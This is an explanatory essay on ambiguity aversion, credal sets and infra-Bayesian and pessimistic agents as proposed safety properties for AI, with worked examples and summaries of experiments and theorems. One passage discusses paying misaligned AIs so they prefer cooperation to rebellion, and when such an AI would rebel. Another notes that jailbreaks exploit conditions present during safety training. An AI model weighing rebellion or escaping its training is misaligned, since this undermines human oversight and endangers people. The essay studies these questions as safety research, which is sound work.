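# Ambiguity aversion and imprecise credences as safety properties for AI agents

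## What are imprecise credences and ambiguity aversion, and why might they make an AI agent safer?

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. In the standard account of rational choice, an agent has one credence for every event relevant to its decision. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds the products to get the expected value. It then takes the action with the highest expected value. The agent's credences before it sees any evidence form a precise prior, which is a single probability distribution over hypotheses. Critics find this too demanding because an agent in an unfamiliar situation may have no good reason to put the chance of some event at 12% rather than 30%. An imprecise credence lets it keep the whole range. Such models have a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's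 *Imprecise Probabilities*, and interest in them has grown in recent years.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Economists also call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that can't be measured. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. The idea developed in economics, statistics and philosophy, partly to describe how people choose and partly as a theory of how they should. Some researchers now propose it for AI agents (systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision). They suggest that an agent unsure of its probabilities should avoid actions that would go very badly under some of the probabilities it can't rule out.

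### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg asked people to choose between two bets on a ball drawn at random: $100 if it is red, or $100 if it is black. He then asked them to choose between two more: $100 if it is red or yellow, or $100 if it is black or yellow.

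A third of the balls are red, so the probability b of drawing a black ball is between 0 and 2/3, and the probability of drawing a yellow ball is 2/3 − b.

| $100 if the ball is | Expected value | With black and yellow equally likely | Lowest possible expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 100 × 1/3 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | 100 × b | $33.33 | $0 |
| red or yellow | 100 × (1 − b) | $66.67 | $33.33 |
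| black or yellow | 100 × 2/3 | $66.67 | $66.67 |

The last column gives each bet's lower expectation, the smallest expected value it has for any b that the urn allows.

People very often prefer red to black in the first choice, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow in the second. No precise prior fits both preferences, because the first requires b < 1/3 and the second requires 2/3 > 1 − b, so b > 1/3. Changing how much a person values $100 doesn't remove the conflict, since every bet has the same two payoffs and only the chance of the better one varies. Ranking the bets by their lower expectations does fit both preferences, since red has $33.33 against nothing for black, and black-or-yellow has $66.67 against $33.33 for red-or-yellow.

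Ellsberg gathered his answers "under absolutely nonexperimental conditions", and they varied. A smaller group chose the reverse pattern, and a few economists, including Paul Samuelson, stuck to the standard theory. Ellsberg was impressed that many people kept to their choices after thinking through the conflict, including L. J. Savage, who had written the axioms that the choices break. This is decent evidence that thoughtful people find these choices reasonable, but weaker evidence that they are right, and Ellsberg left that question open. He did insist that such people are conservative and need not be pessimistic. In his view, they give extra weight to the worst possible mix in the urn when they act, but they do not believe that the urn holds it.

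### Credal sets and three decision rules

Each value of b gives a different probability distribution for the urn. A set of distributions that together represent one agent's beliefs is called a credal set. Every distribution in the set assigns an option an expected value, and the smallest of these values is the option's lower expectation. A precise prior is a credal set with a single member, while complete ignorance is the set of all distributions. Evidence moves an agent from complete ignorance towards a precise prior, since a player who has seen a few balls drawn can drop the mixes that no longer look reasonable.

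As long as all the distributions favour the same option, the choice is easy. When they disagree, the agent needs a rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, contrast three:

- The worst-case rule, or maximin expected utility, selects the option with the highest lower expectation.
- Maximality permits an option unless some other option is better under every distribution in the credal set.
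- E-admissibility permits an option if it is best under at least one distribution in the credal set.

With only one distribution in the set, each of them amounts to maximizing expected utility.

Suppose an AI agent looks after a company's servers and has to decide whether to install an update. Installing a sound update is worth 10 units, installing a faulty one is worth −30, and waiting is worth 0. The agent finds two priors plausible, one with a 5% chance of a fault and the other with a 40% chance.

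| Option | Expected value if a fault is 5% likely | Expected value if a fault is 40% likely | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | 8 | −6 | −6 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule selects waiting, because 0 is higher than −6. Maximality permits both options, since neither is better under both priors. E-admissibility also permits both, because installing is best under the first prior and waiting is best under the second. An agent using either of these last two rules needs a default action for when its rule doesn't single out an option. The default is often to do nothing or keep the status quo. If the default is to wait, all three agents wait, but if company policy is to install updates unless there is a definite reason against it, only the worst-case agent waits.

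An agent that instead averages the two priors into a precise one puts the chance of a fault at 22.5%, expects to gain 1 unit, and installs. If that average is right, the cautious agent gives up 1 unit on average every time it waits. Caution also depends on how wide the credal set is. If the second prior had put the chance of a fault at 20%, installing would be worth 2 units even under that prior, and all three rules would require it.

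Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options. His example has six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%, and three of them are enough to separate the rules. The first pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, the second pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and the third pays 2.35 either way. The worst-case rule selects the sure 2.35, because the expected value could be as low as 1.2 for the first bet and 2.28 for the second. But the sure bet never has the highest expected value, because the first bet beats it whenever the chance of heads is below about 41%, and the second beats it whenever that chance is above 35%. E-admissibility therefore excludes the sure bet, while maximality keeps it because neither of the other two bets beats it across the whole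 range.

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can thus choose an option that isn't best under any of its own distributions. It could do better by randomizing. If it takes the first bet with probability 20% and the second with probability 80%, its expected value is 2.4 whatever the coin's bias.

Ignorance also affects the rules differently. If the credal set shrinks, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options or fewer. The worst-case rule usually selects a single option however little the agent knows, and under complete ignorance it compares actions only by their worst outcomes. Ellsberg thought this too extreme because it ignores any evidence the agent has. He proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its lower expectation and its expected value under the agent's best-guess probabilities, with more weight on the latter as confidence in those probabilities grows.

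### How ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion

Risk aversion is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value, even when all the probabilities are known. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is risk-averse, and gives up $10 in expected value to avoid the gamble.

An agent that values every dollar equally accepts the gamble on the fair coin, because its expected value of $50 is more than $40. With Troffaes's coin, the chance of heads may be as low as 28%, so the lower expectation of the same gamble is $28, and under the worst-case rule the agent takes the $40 instead. This agent is averse to ambiguity but not to risk. A risk-averse agent with a precise credence of 50% in heads for both coins treats the two offers alike.

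The best-developed proposal for building caution into AI systems concerns risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) argues that companies should train AIs to prefer $40 for sure to a 50% chance of $100. It recommends that they aim for the utility function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets the strength of the aversion. With α at 0.01, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.32. Utility rises quickly at first and then flattens out below 1, so a vast fortune is worth barely more to the AI than a few hundred dollars. The AI also does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer.

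The purpose is to make misaligned AIs, those with goals their developers did not intend, prefer modest pay to rebellion. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity, and gives itself a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would demand more than half the universe to stay loyal. An AI with the utility function above would accept far less. If it also gives rebellion a 50% chance of success, and thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promise, an offer worth about $394 today would be enough. Forethought converts this into roughly ten cents a day. More aversion would not necessarily be better, because an AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with near certainty than cooperate for a larger sum that is only likely.

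Forethought concedes that an AI almost certain of victory would rebel anyway. It also concedes that nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to seize power, so an attitude learned on small gambles has to carry over to enormous ones. In Forethought's first experiments with language models, the attitude carried over substantially but imperfectly. Forethought also warns against giving a risk-averse AI the sole goal of maximizing human welfare, because such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to guard against a small chance of something even worse.

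All of this takes the AI's probabilities as given. If its 50% is badly wrong, risk aversion does nothing to correct it. Ambiguity aversion is meant to address that kind of error, but here it could favour either cooperation or rebellion. If the AI puts the chance of a successful rebellion anywhere between 30% and 70%, and the chance of payment at 51%, the worst-case rule favours cooperation. If it is instead sure of its 50% chance in a fight but unsure whether humans will keep their word, the same rule favours rebellion. A long record of kept promises would matter even more to an ambiguity-averse AI than to the one Forethought describes.

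*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two models of who should decide how cautious an agent is. In the first, the agent is a proxy for its user and copies the user's attitude to risk, so a diner who would go to a fashionable restaurant without a reservation gets an assistant that would take the same chance. In the second, the agent is an off-the-shelf tool, and the developer sets its risk attitude or constrains it tightly. The paper classes ambiguity aversion as one kind of risk aversion and concentrates on another, the wish to avoid the worst outcomes. The example of the two coins is a reason to keep risk and ambiguity separate, since a developer could instil one attitude without changing the other. If ambiguity aversion is meant to protect the public, the tool model suits it better, because a user who can switch the caution off may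 put other people at risk.

Ellsberg had already noted that his rule favours the status quo, because the odds of a familiar course of action seem better known than those of a new one. He added that this confidence in the familiar may be self-deceptive.

Much of the appeal for AI safety comes from that tilt. The main hope is that a pessimistic agent, which plans against the worst world-model among those it finds plausible, will take fewer catastrophic actions, because it has a reason to avoid anything that would end in disaster under one of those models. Another hope is that it will resist fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh every ordinary consideration, as in the thought experiment of Pascal's mugging. An agent with imprecise credences can also be honest about its ignorance, whereas a precise prior requires it to give a single probability. One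 worry is that an agent focused on avoiding the worst case will do something drastic to prevent it, or will rule out every useful action. Other people or AI systems might also learn to exploit its caution. Even without these problems, the agent may perform worse than one with a good precise prior because it turns down gains it could have had.

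## What goes wrong when an agent trusts a single precise prior, and what does caution cost instead?

A precise prior works well if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition learning theorists call realizability. A Bayesian agent starts with a precise prior and uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards the hypotheses that best predicted the evidence. If the problem is realizable, the agent should eventually act as if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian agents depend on realizability.

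### Why the truth may be missing

An agent can only reason with hypotheses it has the computing power to use, so if its environment is too complex, none of these hypotheses will describe it perfectly. Diffractor (the pen name of Alexander Appel) and Kosoy argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that any AI with general intelligence is in this position. Its environment is the whole world, which contains the AI itself and possibly other agents that are even more complex. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb (2025) describes the same predicament, in which an agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible when it starts to learn.

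Other people make this worse by responding to what they expect the agent to do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars, whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate. A car that models traffic as a fixed process leaves out how those drivers adapt to it.

Bayes' rule doesn't reveal when every hypothesis is wrong, because it only compares them with one another. Suppose the agent that looks after a company's servers gains 10 units from a sound update and loses 30 from a faulty one. It considers only two fault rates, 5% and 80%, and initially thinks them equally likely. The true rate is 30%. After 20 updates, six of them faulty, the odds are about 177 to 1 in favour of the 5% rate, since 14 sound updates would be extremely unlikely if 80% were faulty. The agent is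 now more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis, so it expects to gain almost 8 units from each update it installs, when on average it loses 2.

An agent that kept the whole range from 5% to 80% as its credal set, and followed the worst-case rule, would wait and lose nothing. If the true rate were 10%, however, each update would be worth 6 units, which the agent would forgo by waiting. The worst-case rule also depends on a weaker kind of realizability, that the true rate lies within the range. If the true rate were 90%, the actual expected value could fall below the agent's lower expectation.

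A Bayesian agent could fix the problem in this example by spreading its prior over every fault rate from 0 to 100%, and its estimate would then settle near 30%. But in the open world, the prior may next omit something of a different kind, such as attackers who learn which updates the agent accepts, and a finer prior over fixed fault rates doesn't cover that.

### How infra-Bayesianism works

Infra-Bayesianism is Kosoy and Appel's attempt to build a theory of learning for agents that lack the true hypothesis. Its hypotheses can leave most of the world undescribed. In Diffractor and Kosoy's example, every other bit in a sequence is 0, and an agent may be able to learn this even if the remaining bits are far too complex to predict. The corresponding hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with that regularity, whatever they imply about the other bits.

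The agent judges a plan by its lower expectation across the set. Diffractor and Kosoy call whatever picks the worst member "Murphy", but they don't claim that the world is hostile. The lower expectation is a floor, and the agent does better than that if the world isn't hostile.

The members of the set are slightly more elaborate than probability distributions. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, each is an evaluator that consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and an offset b, neither of them negative. If f is the total reward that a plan earns in each history, the evaluator gives the plan the score

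a(f) = λ·E_μ[f] + b

where E_μ[f] is the expected reward under μ. An ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. A set of evaluators Ψ, which the theory calls an infradistribution, gives the plan the lowest score that any of its members gives it.

An agent that has meaningful probabilities for several such sets can combine them in an ordinary mixture, weighting their scores by those probabilities. If it has no such probabilities, it can pool the sets' members into one larger, unweighted set, which gets the score of its worst member.

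In the earlier update example, an agent that mixes the two priors equally installs, while one that pools them waits. An agent can also nest the two operations. Suppose it is 90% confident in a supplier's tests, which put the fault rate at 5%, and thinks that if the tests are unreliable the rate could be anything from 5% to 40%. Installing is worth 8 units at a 5% rate and −6 at 40%, so its lower expectation is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−6) = 6.6 units, and an agent that decides by the worst case still installs.

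### Why the update keeps the value of ruled-out branches

Updating a set of probability distributions is harder than updating one. The obvious method is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and then compare plans by their worst cases again. An agent that does this may abandon a plan it had judged best, even though the plan already allowed for everything the agent has since learned.

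Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate the problem with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It assigns no probabilities to the two environments it might be in. In COPY, it receives 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it receives 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads" if the coin lands heads, and 0.5 for either word if the coin lands tails.

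The agent plans to say "tails" when the coin lands tails, because this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. It still has to decide what to say when the coin lands heads.

| Word when the coin lands heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

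In each sum, the first number comes from the heads branch and the second from the tails branch. So before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" in both cases.

If the coin lands heads and the agent discards the tails branch, "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both words then have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan. The infra-Bayesian update restores that reason by moving the value of the discarded branch into the offset. COPY gets an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0.25, and the comparison matches the table.

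In general, after an observation L, the update changes each evaluator as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

Here μL keeps only the histories that agree with the observation, and g is the reward the agent's plan earns in each history. The last term is the expected reward from the histories that the observation rules out. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1 scores 1. If the set has a single member, this update gives the same result as Bayes' rule.

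The drawback of this consistency is that the agent has to keep track of how well it would have done in situations that never arose. Two agents with the same evidence and the same set of environments may act differently if they had different plans for those situations.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

Most work on infra-Bayesianism has been mathematical. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation for a simple class of learning problems. Their agent stores only the corner points of its set of evaluators, because no other member can ever be the worst. The update creates no new corners, so the calculation stays manageable.

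They tested it mainly on bandits, which are repeated choices between options called arms. In the basic version, an arm gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. They measured regret, which is how much less expected reward an agent gets than the best policy for someone who knows the true world. As a first check, they gave the agent a single evaluator with the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent. The two agents' results matched exactly across four bandits, as the theory requires.

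In the next experiment, the first arm gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism could change these probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm because its worst-case probability of 0.4 is higher than the first arm's 0.3. The agent's regret can reach 0.3 per pull, when the probabilities are 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second. An agent that always pulls the first arm can have a regret of 0.5 per pull, when they are 0.3 and 0.8.

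That advantage depends on which Bayesian agent is used for comparison. Aryal and colleagues used agents that were certain of one corner of the allowed range, and some of these preferred the first arm. They acknowledge that a uniform prior over the range also selects the second arm. A Bayesian with no special information would have done just as well. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns from the first arm. Even if that arm kept paying more, the agent would stay with the second, because past payouts put no limit on what a hostile mechanism does next. This is sensible against a real opponent, but if the mechanism is merely unfamiliar, the agent gives up the higher payouts for no benefit.

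Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. The agent can take a closed box alone or take an open box as well, and a predictor puts money in the closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. The open box held $1, and the closed box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth $10 × α on average and taking both is worth $11 − $10 × α, so taking only the closed box is better when α exceeds 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result concerns how it handles being predicted and has little bearing on caution under ambiguity.

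### The trap bandit

The most informative experiment includes a catastrophe. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, the arm with the 0.7 probability also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a precise prior over both which arm is which and whether the world is safe or risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for the arms but assigns none to whether the world is safe or risky.

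The reported regrets imply how long each run lasts and how dangerous the trap is. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 to regret, so the highest reported regret of 40 implies runs of 100 pulls. In risky worlds the highest is 960, or 9.6 per pull. The regret from each pull of the trapped arm is 1,000 times the chance of catastrophe, minus the 0.4 in extra reward that the arm yields, so that chance must be 1%. The last column of the table uses these figures to convert the median regrets.

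| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | Equivalent in pulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 1 of the trapped arm |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 1 of the trapped arm |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 63.5 of the trapped arm |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 99 of the worse arm |
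| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 1 of the worse arm |

The Bayesian with the wrong prior seems to have kept pulling the trapped arm until a catastrophe occurred. An agent that did this would have a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 pulls, close to the 65% in the table. Each pull without a catastrophe lowers the agent's probability that the world is risky, from 1% at the start to about 0.5% after 63 such pulls. Aryal and colleagues also tried Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this lowered the median regret only to 595.2.

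In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100 in the median run, earning about 30 units when it could have earned 70. More time wouldn't have helped, because the worse arm gives the same reward in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it provides no information about the trap. To learn that the world is safe, the agent would have to pull the other arm and take the risk it has decided to avoid.

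Whether caution is worth the lost reward depends on how common risky worlds are. A trapped pull loses 10 units in expected catastrophes and gains 0.4 in extra reward, so a Bayesian agent avoids the trap once it thinks the world is more than 4% likely to be risky. For the table's third row, Aryal and colleagues deliberately chose a severely wrong prior, 1% when the truth was 99%. A Bayesian that had hedged slightly, with a prior of 5% or 10%, would also have avoided the trap. When only 1% of worlds are risky, a Bayesian that knows this still loses about 600 in a typical risky world, but its average loss over all worlds is about 6, much less than the roughly 40 that the cautious agent gives up.

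The experiment also tests a narrower problem than the one that motivates infra-Bayesianism. Every agent had the true world among its hypotheses, so the problem was realizable, and the Bayesian agent failed because it put too little weight on the true world. Aryal and colleagues also chose the distinction between safe and risky worlds and gave it to the agent. An agent in the open world would have to discover which distinction matters.

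The work is a workshop paper on problems without states, in which no action changes the situation the agent faces next. Aryal and colleagues list other limits, including small hypothesis spaces and regret that grows in proportion to time. They show that infra-Bayesian agents can run, and that caution about the right thing prevents a disaster that a bad prior can lead to. The experiments offer no evidence that such an agent would be cautious about the right thing without help.

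### What a Bayesian can reply

A Bayesian can object that none of this calls for a new decision rule. An expected-utility maximizer will avoid a catastrophe if its utility is low enough, and the prior should reflect any uncertainty about its probability. Such an agent becomes defensive when evidence suggests that the world is hostile and relaxes when it doesn't, whereas the worst-case agent in the first bandit stays defensive forever.

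The worst-case rule also doesn't protect against bad outcomes in general, because it is cautious only about ambiguity and judges gambles with known probabilities by their expected value. Suppose the server agent can run a migration that earns 20 units if it succeeds but has a known 1% chance of destroying a database, which would lose 1,000 units. The migration's expected value is 9.8 units. The agent could instead make a repair that is sure to earn between 9 and 30 units, but it has no idea where in that range. Under the worst-case rule, it runs the migration, since 9.8 is more than 9. A Bayesian agent that expects the repair to earn about 20 units chooses the repair, which doesn't put the database at risk.

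If the agent avoided this by treating all its uncertainty as ambiguity, it would have no reason to prefer one action to another, because almost any action would end in disaster under some conceivable hypothesis. The agent must therefore be ambiguity-averse about some things and not others, and Bayesians object that the rule doesn't specify which.

Another argument holds that a sufficiently open-minded Bayesian already plans for something close to the worst case. A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability that shrinks with the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any fixed algorithm, "the input of this length on which the algorithm runs slowest" is a short description, so a simplicity prior over inputs gives that input a fixed share of the probability however long the inputs become. The algorithm's average running time under this prior is therefore of the same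 order as its worst. If the same held for plans, a Bayesian with this prior would take worst cases seriously without any special rule, but this extension is still a conjecture. The fixed share may also be tiny, since it halves with every extra bit in the description, and no computer can calculate a full simplicity prior.

Kosoy answers the charge of excessive pessimism by saying that her agents assume the worst only about what they cannot learn. Murphy operates inside each hypothesis, but the agent has a prior over hypotheses and updates it on evidence. One hypothesis might be that a certain kind of accident happens at most once in a million days. If experience supports this, the agent stops planning for more frequent accidents. Kosoy also levels the charge of arbitrariness at Bayesians. A Bayesian with limited computing power has to assume, falsely, that the whole world is simple and easy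 to compute, while an infra-Bayesian has to assume this only of some of the world's features.

This is a good answer to the claim that infra-Bayesian agents must be paralysed by every conceivable disaster. It is less helpful for the agent in the trap bandit, which gave its hypotheses about risk no weights at all. If that agent instead divided its weight between the hypothesis that the world is safe and the hypothesis that it could be either safe or dangerous, then once it knew which arm gave more reward, it would pull that arm only if the weight on the second hypothesis were below 4%. The Bayesian has the same threshold, and this agent also needs a precise number to decide which side of it to be on. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore most attractive where an agent can learn reliable limits on what may go wrong before it has to act, which the agent in the trap bandit can't do without risking the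 catastrophe.

### When a hypothesis stops making predictions

Ambiguity also arises in AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal Bayesian agent, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI has a simplicity prior over all environments that a program can generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some of those programs stop producing predictions, and no algorithm can identify them all, so the probabilities that AIXI gives to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1.

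Suppose a hypothesis gives a 70% chance of a reward of 1 and a 20% chance of a reward of 0, and makes no prediction for the remaining 10%. Researchers have usually read such missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read it as ignorance. The agent then has a credal set with one distribution for every way of sharing out the 10%, and the expected reward is between 0.7 and 0.8.

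Wyeth and Hutter score plans under this reading with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that works even when probabilities don't add up to 1. Here it equals the lower expectation over the credal set, which is 0.7 in the example. An agent that reads the gap as death, with no reward afterwards, also gets 0.7. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give the same score when rewards are never negative and can be 0. In that case, standard AIXI already acts as if it were averse to ambiguity.

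Treating the end of the interaction as death and treating it as ignorance give different values when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action pays 1 at each step, and a risky one pays 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction. The weight on rewards halves at each step. If the end means death, the safe action is worth 1 and the risky one 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. The risky action is then worth 4/3, so the pessimistic agent chooses it. A worst-case rule can therefore make an agent reckless about an outcome that its reward scale doesn't include.

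A technical advantage of the ignorance reading is that a program can approximate the agent's values from below in cases where the death reading doesn't allow it. But Wyeth and Hutter warn that the ignorance reading doesn't in itself justify pessimism. An agent could instead ignore the hypotheses that have stopped predicting and scale up the remaining probabilities until they add to 1. In the example with the missing 10%, it would put the chance of a reward of 1 at 78% and act as an ordinary Bayesian.

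## Can planning for the worst case prevent an unprecedented catastrophe?

Aryal and colleagues could tell the agent in the trap bandit what to be cautious about, but the designers of a more capable agent may not know. They could program it to avoid every bad outcome if they could list them all, but a complex world has too many ways to go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent for designers who can't write such a list. The agent can hand over a decision to a mentor, which is either a human or a trusted policy.

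### How the agent chooses

A world-model gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. The agent starts with a precise prior over a large set of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by their current probability, or weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.
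3. For every policy (a complete rule for choosing actions), it finds the lowest expected future reward under any of these models. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and later rewards count for less.
4. It picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.
5. It either follows that policy for one step or lets the mentor choose the action.

The models from step 2 form a credal set, and steps 3 and 4 apply the worst-case rule to it. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95% pessimistic" because the models it ignores have a combined probability of at most 5%.

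Suppose an agent has three world-models with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and has to choose between a novel plan and an ordinary one.

| Plan | Model A (0.6) | Model B (0.3) | Model C (0.1) | Bayesian average | Lowest value at β = 0.5 | Lowest value at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A Bayesian agent chooses the novel plan. So does a pessimistic agent with β = 0.5, because model A alone has enough weight and the agent considers no other model. With β = 0.8, the agent also considers model B, which predicts trouble, so it chooses the ordinary plan. If model C predicted the trouble instead, an agent with β = 0.8 would still choose the novel plan, because it would consider model C only if β were at least 0.9.

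For step 5, the agent also keeps a set of models of the mentor's behavior. It draws one mentor-model and one world-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. The agent defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds the value from step 4 by more than a random positive margin. If the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the step 4 value is 0.6 and the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent defers 15% of the time. Deferring provides nearly all of the agent's exploration, because its pessimism makes it unlikely to try new things itself. The agent also defers whenever even its best policy has a lowest value of 0.

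### What Cohen and Hutter proved

The main results assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. The results about performance also assume that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor-models, and that actual rewards never fall below some small positive number.

On those assumptions, the agent's policy is eventually worth at least as much as the mentor's, though the result gives no bound on how long this takes. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so it doesn't count opportunities the agent has already wasted. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

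Cohen and Hutter also prove that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to 0. The mentor may always need to be available, though, because the agent can ask less and less often without ever stopping.

The safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. An event E is any condition on the agent's history up to and including its latest action. Under a condition on how hard E is to recognize, the theorem puts the probability that the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time at no less than

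1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

where μ is the true environment, w(μ) is its weight in the prior, and c_E is a positive number that depends on E. As β approaches 1, so does this probability, and it covers the agent's whole lifetime. The mentor can still make E happen. If the mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, then a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause it either.

### Why nobody has to define the catastrophe

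The proof uses μ_E, a doomsday version of the true environment μ. It is identical to μ until E happens, after which every reward is 0. No evidence before E can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. If β is high enough to bring μ_E into the agent's credal set, any plan that immediately causes E has a lowest value of 0. The agent then prefers any plan with a positive lowest value, and if it has no such plan, it defers to the mentor.

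Cohen and Hutter give the agent every world-model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. If a program can check for E within roughly that limit, the set automatically includes μ_E. The designers therefore don't have to write μ_E down and need only a bound on the time and memory it takes to recognize the catastrophe. Cohen explained the design less formally in a forum post with the same title, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), where his example of such an event is "Everyone is probably about to be dead."

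*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) treats the same kind of ambiguity as a threat. Suppose developers train an AI system only on safe responses, and a certain condition holds throughout training. The training data then fit the rule "be safe" and the rule "be safe while the condition holds, and dangerous otherwise" equally well. Most techniques for getting language models to ignore their safety training can be understood as ways of breaking such a condition. Cohen and Hutter instead use the ambiguity to make their agent cautious. Because the data can't rule out disaster after the first break with precedent, the agent has a reason not to make that break itself.

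The same mechanism applies to unprecedented events that the agent didn't cause. Suppose E is "the cameras have just shown a flood". Once they show one, every action completes the event, so every plan's worst-case value is 0 and the mentor takes over. If the rewards continue, they refute μ_E and the agent can drop it. Early on, an agent with a high β may need a lot of the mentor's time for false alarms like this.

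The theorem covers only events that happen as soon as the agent acts, but many catastrophes would take months or years to develop. Designers could instead define E as taking an action that has at least some probability of eventually leading to the catastrophe, and Cohen's post notes that the theorem applies to this event too. But a program that checks for this event has to predict the distant consequences of an action, which may take more computing power than the limit allows. The theorem also does not require the agent to prevent disasters with other causes.

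### How pessimistic is pessimistic enough?

The product c_E · w(μ) in the theorem is the prior weight of μ_E. The chance that the agent breaks the precedent is therefore at most the share of probability it ignores, 1 − β, divided by that weight. This bound keeps the chance below 1% only if the ignored share is less than a hundredth of the weight of μ_E.

That weight can be very small. Under a simplicity prior, it halves with every extra bit a program needs to describe E. Suppose the description takes 30 extra bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.5. Then μ_E has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the agent may ignore only about five trillionths of its probability. If the description takes 40 extra bits, the share it may ignore is about a thousand times smaller.

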